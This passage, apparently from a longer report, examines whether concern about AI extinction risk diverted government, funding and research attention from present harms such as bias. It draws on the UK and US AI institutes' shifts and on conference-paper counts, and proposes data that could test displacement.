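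Evidence that fear of extinction caused the change is much harder to find. The British government wanted economic growth and good relations with the Trump administration, which disliked both caution about AI and work on bias. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defense and pointed to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory (Khlaaf, 2025). Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that Kyle also directed the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for AI research, to focus on defense.

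*Position* (2026) argues that changes like these had separate causes but all moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before a model's release. In March 2025, Wired reported that the American institute's new instructions to its outside partners dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". The word "safety" was removed from the institute's name later that year. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that the word "safety" became toxic to Republicans because it was associated with bias.

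Without concern about existential risk, Britain would probably not have created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and there would have been no promise to study bias there. If so, when the government later withdrew that promise, the study of bias lost almost nothing compared with a world in which the concern had never arisen.

Critics can reply that without the alarm, the £100 million or the ministers' time might have gone to older bodies. One fact in their favor is that in September 2023, two months before the summit, the government disbanded the independent advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had published a review of bias in algorithms. The centre continued under a new name. Its budgets and staffing before and after 2023 would be better evidence of displacement than the institute's name.

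### Agendas and the meaning of "safety"

The critics' best reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that the public was never the main concern. Talk of existential risk might change what officials and companies count as an AI problem, and a survey of readers would not detect this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The paper accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

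*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the best figures for the distraction argument. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

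Silva acknowledges that part of this follows from the definitions, because the study normally counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. But some examples do not depend on that classification. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The filters are safety measures, yet the researchers described and published the harm as an ethics problem. Company safety frameworks have a similar gap. Most set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

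The same data show little sign that safety research displaced ethics research. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at its 2020 level, the displacement rate is about −0.25. Silva reports that the share fell to 4.2% at the mainstream conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics and society. That fall was probably from a peak after 2020, since the mainstream share in 2020 was about 3% if the specialist conferences had their usual proportion of ethics papers that year. Ethics research might still have grown faster without competition from safety research.

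Extinction was also a minor subject of this research. Only 28 of the safety papers were about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most were about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations among 4,564 researchers stayed within either safety or ethics, although just over half of these researchers had used terms from both fields in their papers. This separation makes it easy for researchers in one field to define a problem without input from the other, but it doesn't show that either field took people from the other.

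### Data that could test displacement in institutions

The FBI audits were informative because agents recorded their hours. Regulators and AI institutes could likewise publish staff time by subject, including for years before 2023. Foundations could release rejected applications as well as the grants they made, which would show whether good proposals on present harms became harder to fund as safety grants grew.

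American state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so researchers could follow the same states over time and check whether present harms got fewer hearings in sessions when the relevant committee was considering a bill on catastrophic risk. The conference data already contain authors' names, which would allow a similar test of whether fairness researchers were drawn into safety. Someone could count how many people who published on fairness before 2022 later moved to safety, and compare that with how many had been leaving the subject before.

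Testing the claim about definitions requires an experiment on people who make funding decisions, because surveys of newspaper readers can't show how those decisions are made. Researchers could send grant reviewers identical proposals to study racial bias in a chatbot, describing the work as safety to half of them and as ethics to the other half. If reviewers rated the proposals higher under the safety label, and the gap was wider among those who had just read about extinction, the result would support the critics.
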